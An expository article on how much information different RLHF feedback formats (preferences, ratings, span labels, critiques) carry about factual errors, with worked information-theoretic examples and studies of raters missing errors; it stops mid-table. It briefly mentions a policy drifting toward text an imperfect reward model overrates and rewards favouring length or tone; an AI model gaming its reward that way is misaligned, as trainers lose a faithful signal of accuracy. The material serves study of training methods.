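# How much information pairwise preferences, ratings, critiques and span-level feedback carry about factual errors

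## How a judgement of an answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its answers. A rater, who may be a person or another language model, reads an answer and records an opinion of it. A training program then adjusts the model so that answers of the kind raters liked become more probable. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT, and other developers later adopted it. It is now one of several stages of what developers call post-training, alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

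In this process, the model gets information about whether an answer is true only through the rater's judgement. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the alternative. How much a model can learn about a particular false statement therefore depends on whether the rater noticed it and on the form in which the rater recorded the judgement.

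### One false date, four records

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, collected errors from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine attached. In one of them the chatbot dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023. Wikipedia has November 2020. Suppose that this date stands in the sixth sentence of a ten-sentence biography, and that everything else in the biography is true. A rater who spots the mistake could leave any of these records:

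| Feedback format | What the rater records | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Another biography is better than this one | Whether the date had anything to do with it |
| Rating | 4 out of 5 | What cost the fifth point |
| Sentence label | Sentence six contains an error | Which words are wrong, and what the right date is |
| Critique | "He became a citizen in November 2020, not 2023" | How to turn prose into a training signal |

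The first row is the usual case in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), reproduces a real comparison in which a user asked for the name of the South African president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which had the right name but was also longer and more careful in tone. The stored label is the same whichever of these differences led to the user's choice.

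On an example five-point rating scale that Lambert gives, a 4 means "correct, clear, and useful", while "partially correct" appears only at 2, together with confusing or incomplete. A clear and nearly flawless biography with one wrong year does not fit any score on such a scale well. Under the instructions, a rater who gives it a 4 has labelled it correct.

### From judgements to an update

Training starts with a model that developers have already tuned to answer questions, using examples of good answers. The model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and raters compare them. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. Raters cannot read everything the model will write during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in their place. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single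 number for a whole answer instead of predicting the next word. Developers train it to score the preferred answer in each pair above the other. Only the difference between the two scores matters, because adding the same amount to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, as Liu and colleagues note. The scale therefore has no point at which an answer starts to count as true.

The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, now writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and an update shifts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters and the policy will drift towards whatever text it overrates. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The full objective is to maximise

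E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy π writes to it, r the reward model's score, and π_ref a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree, and large when the policy favours text that the frozen copy would hardly ever produce. The constant β sets the price of drifting. The KL penalty has become less common: Lambert reports that many recent recipes for reasoning models switch it off entirely.

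An answer is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training assigns each token a signed weight, called its advantage. The update makes a token more likely in that context if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Algorithms differ in where they get this weight.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses another network, the value model, to predict at every token how much reward the finished answer will earn. A token's advantage reflects how that prediction changed after it, so tokens in the same answer can get different weights even though the reward model gives only one score at the end. For Teixeira's date to be penalized, the prediction would have to fall at "2023", which will happen only if the value model has learned to associate that year with lower reward. PPO also limits each step by dropping a token from the update once its probability has moved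 in the intended direction by more than a set proportion.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the value model. The policy writes several answers to one prompt. Each answer's score, minus the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation, becomes the advantage of every token in that answer. Suppose the score is the share of true sentences, and the policy writes four biographies of Teixeira, three flawless and one with the wrong date. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. The average is 0.975, the standard deviation is about 0.043, and the flawed biography's advantage is about −1.73. Every token in that biography gets this same weight, including the wrong "2023", his correct birthplace and the commas. True facts that also appear in the three flawless biographies get +0.58 from each of them, so the updates for those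 facts roughly cancel. A true fact that appears only in the flawed biography gets only the negative weight. If all four biographies contained the same wrong date and scored 0.9, all four advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing about the error.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also drops the reward model. It trains on stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and measuring both changes against the frozen starting model. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the penalty on a rejected biography applies to all ten sentences. KTO, a related method, uses a good-or-bad label on each answer instead of pairs.

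### Two senses of "factual error"

Teixeira's date is an error because the statement is false. Many studies use a different definition and count a statement as an error when the document supplied for checking contradicts it or fails to support it. Min and colleagues chose this second definition because sources conflict, which they argue makes it more workable to ask whether a particular trusted source supports a statement. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave their raters a set of passages with each question and had them mark facts that were incorrect or that the passages could not verify.

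A statement marked as unsupported is not necessarily false. Min and colleagues took 30 of PerplexityAI's statements that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia and sorted them by cause. In 13 cases, a specific Wikipedia sentence contradicted the statement. Seven more could be identified as errors only by reading the whole page, often because it didn't mention something one would expect it to. For instance, the chatbot listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but neither the actress's page nor the film's page mentions the other. Six statements were subjective or irrelevant, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent with itself. In the last three cases the annotators were mistaken, typically because the support was on a different page, so penalizing all 30 statements would have penalized some true ones.

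### Splitting an answer into claims

A single sentence is often partly right and partly wrong. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues examined, the average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their method, FActScore, breaks an answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and scores the answer by the share that Wikipedia supports. Sentence six of the biography contains at least two atomic facts: that Teixeira became an American citizen, which is supported, and that this happened in November 2023, which is not. In 2023, InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and PerplexityAI 71%. Checking one answer by hand cost about $4, so the team also built an automatic version that uses document retrieval and a language model.

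The choice of unit changes how large an error looks. At 4.4 claims per sentence, the ten-sentence biography has about 44 claims, so one false claim leaves it with a score of 98%. Counted by sentences, it scores 90%. If the whole answer is judged only on whether it contains any error, it fails. Claim counting also rests on assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the tool, restates: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source does not conflict with itself, and that all facts matter equally. The last is plainly a convenience. Leaving out uncertain claims can also raise an answer's score, since the measure ignores omissions.

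Later tools follow the same basic steps. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes how one model splits each sentence into claims, a search module fetches evidence for each claim, and a verifier labels the claim supported or not supported. A usable claim must be checkable, follow from the original sentence, and make sense alone ("he became a citizen" is useless unless "he" is identified). FActScore relied on Wikipedia and on biographies. SAFE (2024) instead searches the web for each claim, and VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a faster successor, VeriFastScore, in which a small trained model extracts and checks all the claims in roughly one pass. In *EAVer* (2026), a single agent does every step. It splits the answer into claims, states its confidence in each, groups them by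 the person or thing they concern, and searches only for groups in which some claim has medium or low confidence.

The resulting scores are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods for improving factual accuracy and scored them all the same way. Switching the evidence source or the judging model affected the results more than any training method did. Discarding true claims irrelevant to the prompt lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method whose models gave long answers.

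### Where the error can get lost

Between the biography and the policy's next update, information about the false date can disappear at four points.

A rater may miss a factual error, such as a wrong year, because nothing in a fluent paragraph reveals it and catching it takes a search or prior knowledge. A more detailed feedback format does not help the rater catch the error, and it can do harm. If raters mark false sentences and leave the rest blank, a false sentence they overlook enters the data as if someone had checked it and found it correct.

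The feedback format may have no place to record the error a rater found. When a rater marks an answer as the worse of two, or gives it 4 out of 5, because of an error they can identify exactly, the stored record doesn't include that error.

Then the reward model may fail to learn it. Across thousands of comparisons the winners tend to share surface traits, and Lambert lists length, formatting and agreement with the user among the known biases of preference data. Unlike these traits, the year of Teixeira's citizenship does not recur across pairs, and a reward model can recognise that error in a new answer only if it already holds the fact or has a document to compare with. Replacing the learned reward with one computed by rules or claim checks removes this weakness but can still leave others. Amatya and colleagues found that the rewards in their five methods favoured length, format or brevity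 over accuracy. One reward credited any claim that evidence supported, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained with it contained claims irrelevant to the prompt. Apart from two results on long answers, no method significantly beat the untrained model.

The last loss of information happens in the update, when the penalty spreads to correct text. Wu and colleagues give the example of a two-sentence answer. The first sentence wrongly says that water takes longer to boil at high altitude, and the second correctly says that it boils there at a lower temperature. A reward model trained on preferences gives the whole answer −0.35, attached to its final token. Their sentence-level factuality reward gives −0.5 at the end of the first sentence and +0.5 at the end of the second. Penalising a whole sentence can still penalise correct text. Sentence six, for example, is right that Teixeira became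 an American citizen but gives the wrong year. *BALTO* (2026) narrows the penalty to the smallest set of tokens that makes a claim false, which here would be the year.

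## How many bits each format can carry about a false statement

A rater who notices the wrong year in Teixeira's biography may respond with anything from a single word ("worse") to a full correction. Information theory uses bits to measure how much information each response carries. If someone assigned an event probability P, learning that it happened provides −log₂ P bits of information, called the surprisal. The result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. If one sentence in ten is false, learning that a particular sentence is false provides 3.32 bits, and learning that it is true provides 0.15.

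Entropy is the average surprisal. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With p = 0.1 this comes to 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the errors E in an answer and the feedback F that a rater leaves, it is

I(E; F) = H(F) − H(F | E)

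H(F | E) is the entropy left in the feedback once every error is known. It comes from taste, chance or carelessness. Subtracting it from H(F) gives the information the feedback carries about the errors.

### Ten sentences and an ideal judge

The figures in the following model are calculated from its assumptions, not taken from a study. An answer has ten sentences, each false with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The pattern of true and false sentences has an entropy of 10 × 0.469 = 4.69 bits, and a judge who labels every sentence correctly conveys all 4.69 bits.

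If the same judge gives only a whole-answer verdict, the answer passes when all ten sentences are true. This happens with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, so the verdict carries H(0.349) = 0.93 bits. An exact count of the errors carries 1.84 bits, the entropy of a distribution in which the count is zero in 34.9% of answers, one in 38.7%, two in 19.4%, three in 5.7% and higher in the remaining 1.3%. A five-point rating that took off one point per error would carry almost exactly as much, though few rating scales work that way. No total can supply the other 2.85 bits, because they identify which sentences are false.

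For a pairwise preference, the judge reads two such answers, whose error patterns together hold 9.38 bits, and picks the one with fewer errors. If a coin settles ties, each answer is equally likely to win, so H(F) is 1 bit. The error counts tie in 31.3% of pairs, and the choice in those pairs is random, so H(F | E) is 0.31 bits. The preference therefore carries 0.69 bits about the errors. If the judge may record a tie instead, a tie has a probability of 31.3% and each answer wins with a probability of 34.4%, so the record carries 1.58 bits.

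Some datasets also record how much better the winner is, on a scale such as "slightly better" to "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that these grades carry much more information than a plain choice, and that the usual training methods mostly ignore them or handle them with hand-picked constants. In the ten-sentence model, recording the exact difference in error counts would raise the figure to 2.47 bits. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength of a preference from clues such as how quickly the rater decided. On synthetic data with simulated response times, it performed as well as the standard method with 61–83% as many comparisons.

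Even a graded comparison only rates one answer relative to another. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a person comparing two poor options can at best call them equal and cannot record that both are poor. In the model, each answer contains at least one false sentence in 42% of pairs (0.651²).

### Judges who miss errors or reward style

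Real judges overlook errors, as later sections document. Suppose a judge flags each false sentence with probability 0.5 and never flags a true one. A flag then appears on 5% of sentences, and H(0.05) is 0.286 bits. Subtracting 0.1 × 1 bit for the randomness in whether a false sentence is flagged leaves 0.186 bits per sentence, or 1.86 bits for the answer. An unflagged sentence is still false 5.3% of the time.

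| Format | Ideal judge | Judge who misses half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Label on every sentence | 4.69 bits | 1.86 bits |
| Exact count of errors seen | 1.84 | 0.52 |
| Whole-answer verdict | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Forced choice between two answers | 0.69 | 0.18 |

The order of the formats doesn't change, but the count and the choice lose proportionally more than the labels.

Preferences also reflect style. Suppose style decides 80% of comparisons, independently of the facts, and errors decide the other 20%. If the judge notices every error, the more accurate answer wins 60% of the time when the error counts differ: the 20% that errors decide, plus half of the 80% that style decides. A choice with 60–40 odds has an entropy of 0.971 bits, 0.029 less than a fair coin toss. Error counts differ in 68.7% of pairs, so the average is 0.02 bits of information per comparison. If the judge misses half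 the errors, the average falls to 0.007.

The information per comparison falls by 97%, from 0.69 to 0.02 bits, even though errors still decide a fifth of the choices. This is because the information in a slightly biased coin shrinks with the square of the bias. The training program could recover some of it if it could predict which answer the rater would favour for its style. It could then treat choices against that prediction as evidence about errors, and a comparison would carry about 0.07 bits. The model also assumes that style and accuracy are unrelated. If careful-sounding answers tend to be more accurate, a choice made on style carries some information about which answers tend to be wrong, but it doesn't help with an error in a careful-sounding answer.

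### Comparing and scoring

In the model a count of errors is better than a comparison, and there is a general argument that it must be. Anyone who has scored two answers can work out which scored higher, whereas nobody can recover the scores from the comparison. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. If Z is computed from Y alone, then Z holds no more information about X than Y does:

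I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The same inequality limits everything that happens after the rater has finished. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) applies the idea to reward functions. If a designer sends k bits about the true reward and an agent builds its own reward function from that message, the mutual information between the two functions is at most k. A reward model trained on comparisons can't learn the location of an error from them if the raters never recorded it, so if the model recognises the error, it is using information from another source.

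In practice, people's direct comparisons can be more accurate than comparisons computed from their scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on a crowdsourcing site, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number, then converted the numbers into comparisons by ordering them. The converted comparisons were less accurate than the direct ones in every experiment. For distances between American cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and converted ones 46%. If people compared items by scoring each one first, the converted comparisons should have been at least as accurate, so Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare this way. These results don't contradict the inequality, which covers only comparisons computed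 from the scores, because a person's direct comparison is a separate measurement with its own noise.

One of the seven tasks is similar to finding factual errors. People either counted the misspelled words in each of eight paragraphs or judged which of two paragraphs had more. Direct comparisons were wrong 40% of the time, and comparisons inferred from the counts were wrong 46% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If people were equally likely to err whichever paragraph had more misspellings, those rates would correspond to about 0.03 and 0.005 bits per comparison. Comparing was also faster, taking the median person 144 seconds against 525 for counting. When Shah and colleagues combined five people's answers, the comparisons still ranked the paragraphs better, but the counts were about as good for estimating the number of misspellings (a squared error of 0.350 against 0.358).

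Their theory explains why neither format is always better. It assumes each item has one true quality score and adds Gaussian noise, with variance σ_c² when people score and σ_o² when they compare. For d items and n judgements spread evenly, the best estimator's worst-case average squared error per item is dσ_c²/n with scores. With comparisons, it is dσ_o²/n multiplied by a factor that depends on the range of qualities and the noise but not on d or n. Collecting more data therefore doesn't change which format is better. The follow-up paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reaches the same conclusion. The theorem's upper bound on the factor is at least 400,000 times its lower bound, so it gives no usable threshold for choosing between formats. Shah and colleagues instead advise measuring the noise in a small pilot with known answers.

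For factual errors, the more important limitation is the assumption of a single quality score. Both formats in the theorem estimate one number per answer, and that number can't be used to locate a false sentence, however many raters contribute.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to put very different formats on one footing. They treat any piece of feedback as a choice c from a set C of things the person could have done instead. Each option corresponds to some behaviour ψ(c) of the system, and the person tends to choose options whose behaviour has a high reward r:

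P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over all options c′ in C. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they nearly always choose the best option. If C contains two answers, this is the standard model behind reward-model training. If it contains segments of one answer, the person's choice shows where the reward lies. Jeon and colleagues describe a hypothetical format of this kind, "credit assignment", in which a person picks the segment with the highest reward. They also propose choosing between formats by expected information gain, the mutual information between the reward and the person's choice. In their simulated environments, demonstrations were the best format to ask for early on, and comparisons became better once the system had a rough estimate of the reward.

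A choice among n options can carry at most log₂ n bits. A rater who names the first false sentence in a ten-sentence answer, or reports that there is none, chooses among eleven options, so the ceiling is 3.46 bits. In the ten-sentence model, an ideal judge's choice carries 3.05 bits, more than three times as much as a verdict on the whole answer. Naming the sentence may require only the same reading as the verdict and reporting one extra number.

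The formula treats bad choices as random, with β setting the amount of randomness, and random errors average out over many raters. This assumption fits factual errors poorly, because a false date that sounds right to nearly everyone misleads most raters in the same way. If raters reliably prefer the answer containing it, the inference will correctly recover the reward function behind their choices, but that function doesn't penalize the false date.

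### What a critique adds

A critique can name the false sentence, the false words and the correction. If a reader knows that exactly one of ten sentences is false, and each is equally likely to be false, learning which one provides log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If the right year could be any of 100 equally likely ones, learning it provides another log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The sentence "He became a citizen in November 2020, not 2023" therefore carries about 10 bits about the error, in addition to the information that there is one. A critique that only establishes that sentence six is wrong carries 3.32 bits, even if it is two pages long. Remarks about tone may be useful for other purposes, but they carry no information about factual errors.

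The information in a correction also depends on the probability its recipient already gave it. A model that gives 2020 a probability of one half gains 1 bit from the correction. The essay *bits per sample*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses this to contrast two kinds of training. A model shown the right answer gains −log p bits, where p is the probability it gave that answer, so it gains most when p is lowest. A model told only whether its own guess was right gains at most H(p) bits on average. In Patel's example, an untrained model completing "The sky is" gives "blue" a probability of 0.001%. Showing it "blue" gives it 16.6 bits, while a right-or-wrong verdict on its own guess gives it about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is almost certain to be wrong.

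Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out how quickly such differences compound. A learner tries to find a hidden solution of L steps, and each step is one of |S| possibilities. Their measure of difficulty is roughly the longest run of attempts in which each attempt could still teach the learner something. Its order of magnitude depends on the feedback:

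| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty | With 10 steps and 100 possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | \|S\|^L | 10²⁰ |
| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| × L | 1,000 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

Most of the gain comes from learning where the mistake is. These results assume that the learner can interpret the feedback, the feedback is unbiased, and the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. The top row is also a worst case, because it describes a learner who has no idea which steps are plausible and hears "wrong" until everything is right. A language model writing a biography gets most of the sentences right from the start.

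Each figure above measures usable information only if the learner can interpret the feedback. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) notes that a line of work starts from the premise that delivered information may not be usable. A correction in a language the model can't read delivers all 10 bits, but the model learns nothing from it. Later sections cover whether training methods make good use of text feedback.

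### How verdicts on whole answers can isolate a false claim

A verdict carries little information, but training on verdicts still improves accuracy because the same claim may appear in many answers. Laboratories use the same principle, called group testing, when they pool blood samples. A clean pool clears everyone in it, and mixing the samples differently each time soon shows who is infected. Similarly, an ideal judge fails every answer that contains a false claim, so only true claims ever appear in answers that pass.

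Pass/fail verdicts on whole answers identify false claims slowly, because true sentences often appear in answers that fail. In the ten-sentence model, a true sentence is in a failing answer whenever at least one of the other nine is false, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. One failing verdict therefore raises the probability that a given sentence is false only from 10% to 15%. If the same claim appears repeatedly, with different sentences around it each time, and every answer fails, the probability that it is false reaches 56% after five failures and 94% after ten. A single sentence label from the same ideal judge would show whether the claim is false. If the judge misses half the errors, a pass no longer proves that a claim is true, and reaching 94% takes roughly 24 appearances.

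Reinforcement learning does this sorting without explicitly tracking each claim. Over many answers, the updates a claim receives because of unrelated claims near it tend to cancel, while those due to the claim itself add up.

This works only if the claims that appear alongside the false one vary. If a model always gives the wrong year when it mentions Teixeira's citizenship, no number of verdicts can show which half of the claim is false. A rare claim is also a problem, because it may appear in only one answer during training.

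### What "one bit per rollout" means

A rollout, or episode, is one complete answer that the policy writes during training. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe the usual signal, a pass-or-fail reward or a preference label, as a single bit per rollout. The company Thinking Machines made the same estimate in *LoRA Without Regret*, which studies training a small add-on to a model instead of all the model's parameters. One run covered about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt it supplied about 320,000 bits. The smallest possible add-on had 3 million parameters and learned as well as full training did, as predicted from this estimate.

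A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when half the answers pass. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the entropy formula above to show that each verdict carries 0.81 bits if two answers in eight pass, and 0.54 if one in eight passes. They built a method that steers groups of attempts towards a 50% pass rate by restarting some of them from part of an earlier attempt. On software tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score after 170 steps instead of 300. The total speed-up was 2.01 times, but part of that came from the computing time saved by the restarts, not from better-balanced verdicts.

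A pass/fail verdict on an answer's factual accuracy falls further below its one-bit maximum as answers get longer. When the model's answer grows from ten sentences to fifty, only 0.5% of answers contain no error. Sentence labels from an ideal judge then carry 23 bits, and the verdict carries 0.05. GRPO learns from differences within a group of answers, so its update is zero when every answer fails. With eight answers per prompt, this happens 96% of the time. A reward equal to the share of true sentences avoids this, and the "one bit per rollout" limit doesn't apply to it because a score with many possible values can carry more than a bit.

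A one-bit verdict can settle more than one question if the answers are linked. Chernowitz (2026), in *Leveraged Learning*, gives the example of a learner who faces two yes-or-no questions and knows only that their answers differ. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so scoring the two predictions separately gives 2 bits of uncertainty. Hearing one answer provides 1 bit and resolves both questions, because the learner already knew how the answers were related, so their joint uncertainty was only 1 bit. Factual errors can be linked in the same way. If a model has confused two fighters with similar names, discovering one wrong date casts doubt on the birthplace and the titles as well. The ten-sentence model leaves out such links by assuming independence.

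The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels as speculative, argues that a few bits can be enough if they concern the task the model is learning. Predicting every token of a text supplies far more bits, but most of them have little to do with whether the model can perform that task, while a verdict on its performance is "all signal". Because the bits are still few, the essay argues, reinforcement learning works when the behaviour needed is already close to what the model does.

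That argument assumes a reward that measures exactly what the trainer wants. A claim checker may come close to this, but a preference label does not. In the example where style decides four comparisons in five, nearly all of the bit is about something other than errors. The condition that the model must already be close also matters. A policy that gives the right year a probability of one half will often write it, and verdicts can make it do so more often. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred possible years writes the right one once in a hundred answers, and a perfect verdict on its choice carries 0.08 bits, whereas a correction would supply the year in one step.

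## What raters notice, and what detailed labels cost

In the ten-sentence model, the weaker judge missed half the errors. Human raters often miss more than half, and an error that nobody notices doesn't affect comparisons, ratings, labels or critiques.

### Crowdworkers and confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied what an overall quality score captures. They gathered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most from four language models and the rest written by people. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained a factual error, repeated itself or refused a reasonable request. The second group also gave overall scores, which followed the errors more closely than the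 first group's did, so it mattered that the groups were separate.

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the first group's scores from the second group's error marks. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it by far less. The regression can't show whether scorers missed an error or saw it and forgave it, though the error-checkers' disagreements suggest that many factual errors went unseen. When several people marked the same texts, their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect was 0.94 for refusals, which raters can spot without looking anything up, and 0.64 for factual errors.

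For a second experiment they generated 1,500 texts, using instructions that the raters did not see. Some told the model to write cautiously, others to write authoritatively, and others to use simple or technical language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers checked 300 texts themselves to estimate the true rates. With refusals left out, the share of texts marked as containing a factual error was:

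| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if all their marks were correct, the crowdworkers caught only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary texts and less than a tenth in the authoritative ones. The researchers' rates come from roughly 60 texts per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% means little. The researchers also had a hypothesis to test, so their judgments may have been biased. But the gap between the two columns is too large for either problem to explain easily.

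These marks were yes-or-no answers to a direct question about factual errors, so a more specific format did not remove the bias. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. However, they earned £0.60 for checking two texts for every kind of error, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. The study also used the majority answer, so it lost any error that only one rater spotted.

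When raters label one kind of fault, other faults affect their judgment. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a text that answered a different prompt. Raters marked these texts as factually wrong more often, even though being off topic did not make their facts less accurate. Overall scores also rose with how assertive a text sounded (a correlation of 0.68), so training on them may reward the tone that best hides errors. The problem has persisted since the models of 2023. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) again found that fluency and citation style strongly shape people's evaluations and can mask inaccuracies.

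### Errors that survive a first reading

More careful raters miss errors too. Cecil and Freedman (*Beyond Majority Vote*, 2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to medical questions. Their first-pass raters were medical professionals, students training for medical careers, and AI researchers. Each rater judged the whole answer on a three-point scale, then went through it section by section, marking errors. GPT-5 searched for errors separately. Where the raters disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed the section and the comments of whoever had flagged it.

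A single first-pass rater found about 20% of the sections that contained an error, according to these reviews. GPT-5 found 71% of those the medical experts confirmed and 80% of those the fact-checkers confirmed. The raters' background made surprisingly little difference, since all three groups, including the medical professionals, found few of the errors. The comparison is biased in GPT-5's favor because its own findings helped determine which sections were reviewed. Fresh runs of GPT-5 and of Google's Gemini did less well, but still far better than a single human rater. Many of the missed errors were serious. The medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgments, which they made before reading any comments.

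The first-pass raters unanimously found an error in only six sections. If Cecil and Freedman had kept only the sections on which raters agreed and treated those labels as the truth, they would have measured GPT-5's precision (the share of its flags that are right) as 2% instead of 90%.

Ratings of whole answers poorly reflected the errors in them. Their correlation with the share of faulty sections was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect match. When an answer had one or two sections and every section contained an error, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

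Cecil and Freedman also took sections from an existing dataset, MedExpert, where GPT-5 flagged an error but the original raters had marked none. Medical experts confirmed 78% of these errors, though they used a broader definition of error than MedExpert's, which focused on potential harm to patients.

Written explanations can be incomplete too. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) built a test set from DeFacto, a collection of people's explanations of what is wrong with machine-written summaries. The explanations often omitted errors, and only 25% were usable without changes. The researchers had a language model propose more errors and reviewed them by hand, but sometimes could not tell whether a proposed error was real.

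Detailed labels have been used longest in translation. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained rater marks the errors in a translation and gives each one a category and a severity. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators, doing their usual work with the source text in front of them, reviewed documents they had already marked. They mostly found errors they had missed the first time. They deleted about 10% of their original marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German.

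### What the agreement figures measure

Researchers often judge a feedback format by how well raters agree when they use it. Wu and colleagues had two workers label the same 300 answers. The workers agreed on whether there was a factual error for 92% of sentences, but seldom on exactly where the error began and ended, so the researchers trained their factual reward model on sentences. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators picked the better of two long answers and marked the passages they liked and disliked. On 100 items that all four annotators judged, agreement was 0.47 for the choice and negligible for exact spans.

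It's tempting to conclude that sentence labels are about twice as reliable as choices, but 92% is a raw percentage and 0.47 is Fleiss' kappa, which allows for lucky agreement:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If each answer in a pair is equally likely to win, raters who guess will agree half the time, so a kappa of 0.47 corresponds to raw agreement of about 74%. Converting the 92% agreement to a kappa requires knowing how often workers marked an error. The training data for Wu and colleagues' factual reward model had 1,600 sentences with an error and 3,411 without. At that ratio, guessing gives 57% agreement, and 92% becomes a kappa of about 0.82. If workers had marked only one sentence in twenty, guessing would give 90.5% agreement, and 92% would be a kappa of 0.16.

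Measures of agreement can differ widely, as Cecil and Freedman's first-pass raters show. Two raters gave a section the same label 85% of the time, nearly always "no error", but Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, is 0.15 for these judgments. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. AC1 calculated from the medical raters' counts is 0.81. None of the three numbers measures how many errors the raters missed, because two raters who both overlook a wrong year still agree.

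Annotators disagree about spans for several reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask theirs to mark everything, so an annotator may have left a passage unmarked that they would have criticised if asked. But agreement is also low among professionals whose job is to mark every error. Riley and colleagues measured the overlap between the characters two translators marked, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.31 to 0.35. Language models also have trouble locating errors. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, tested GPT-5.4 on synthetic errors modelled on newspaper corrections. It had a word-level F1 score of 52%, which combines the share of wrong words found with the share of marked words that were wrong.

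Averaging many small judgements produces steadier scores. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) had raters judge whether long summaries were faithful to their sources, either by scoring the whole summary or by judging each clause, in which case the score was the share of faithful clauses. Judging by clause reduced the standard deviation between raters from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8 for summaries of science fiction stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. Some of this gain arises because individual slips cancel in an average. A steadier score also doesn't mean that raters agree on where the errors are, since two raters can both report that 90% of the clauses are faithful but disagree about which ones.

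### The price of detail

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, proposed a lighter alternative to MQM. Raters still mark every error and its severity, but they skip the categories and then give a score from 0 to 100. The times below come from four studies and cover different amounts of work.

| Task | Time | What the rater produced |
|---|---|---|
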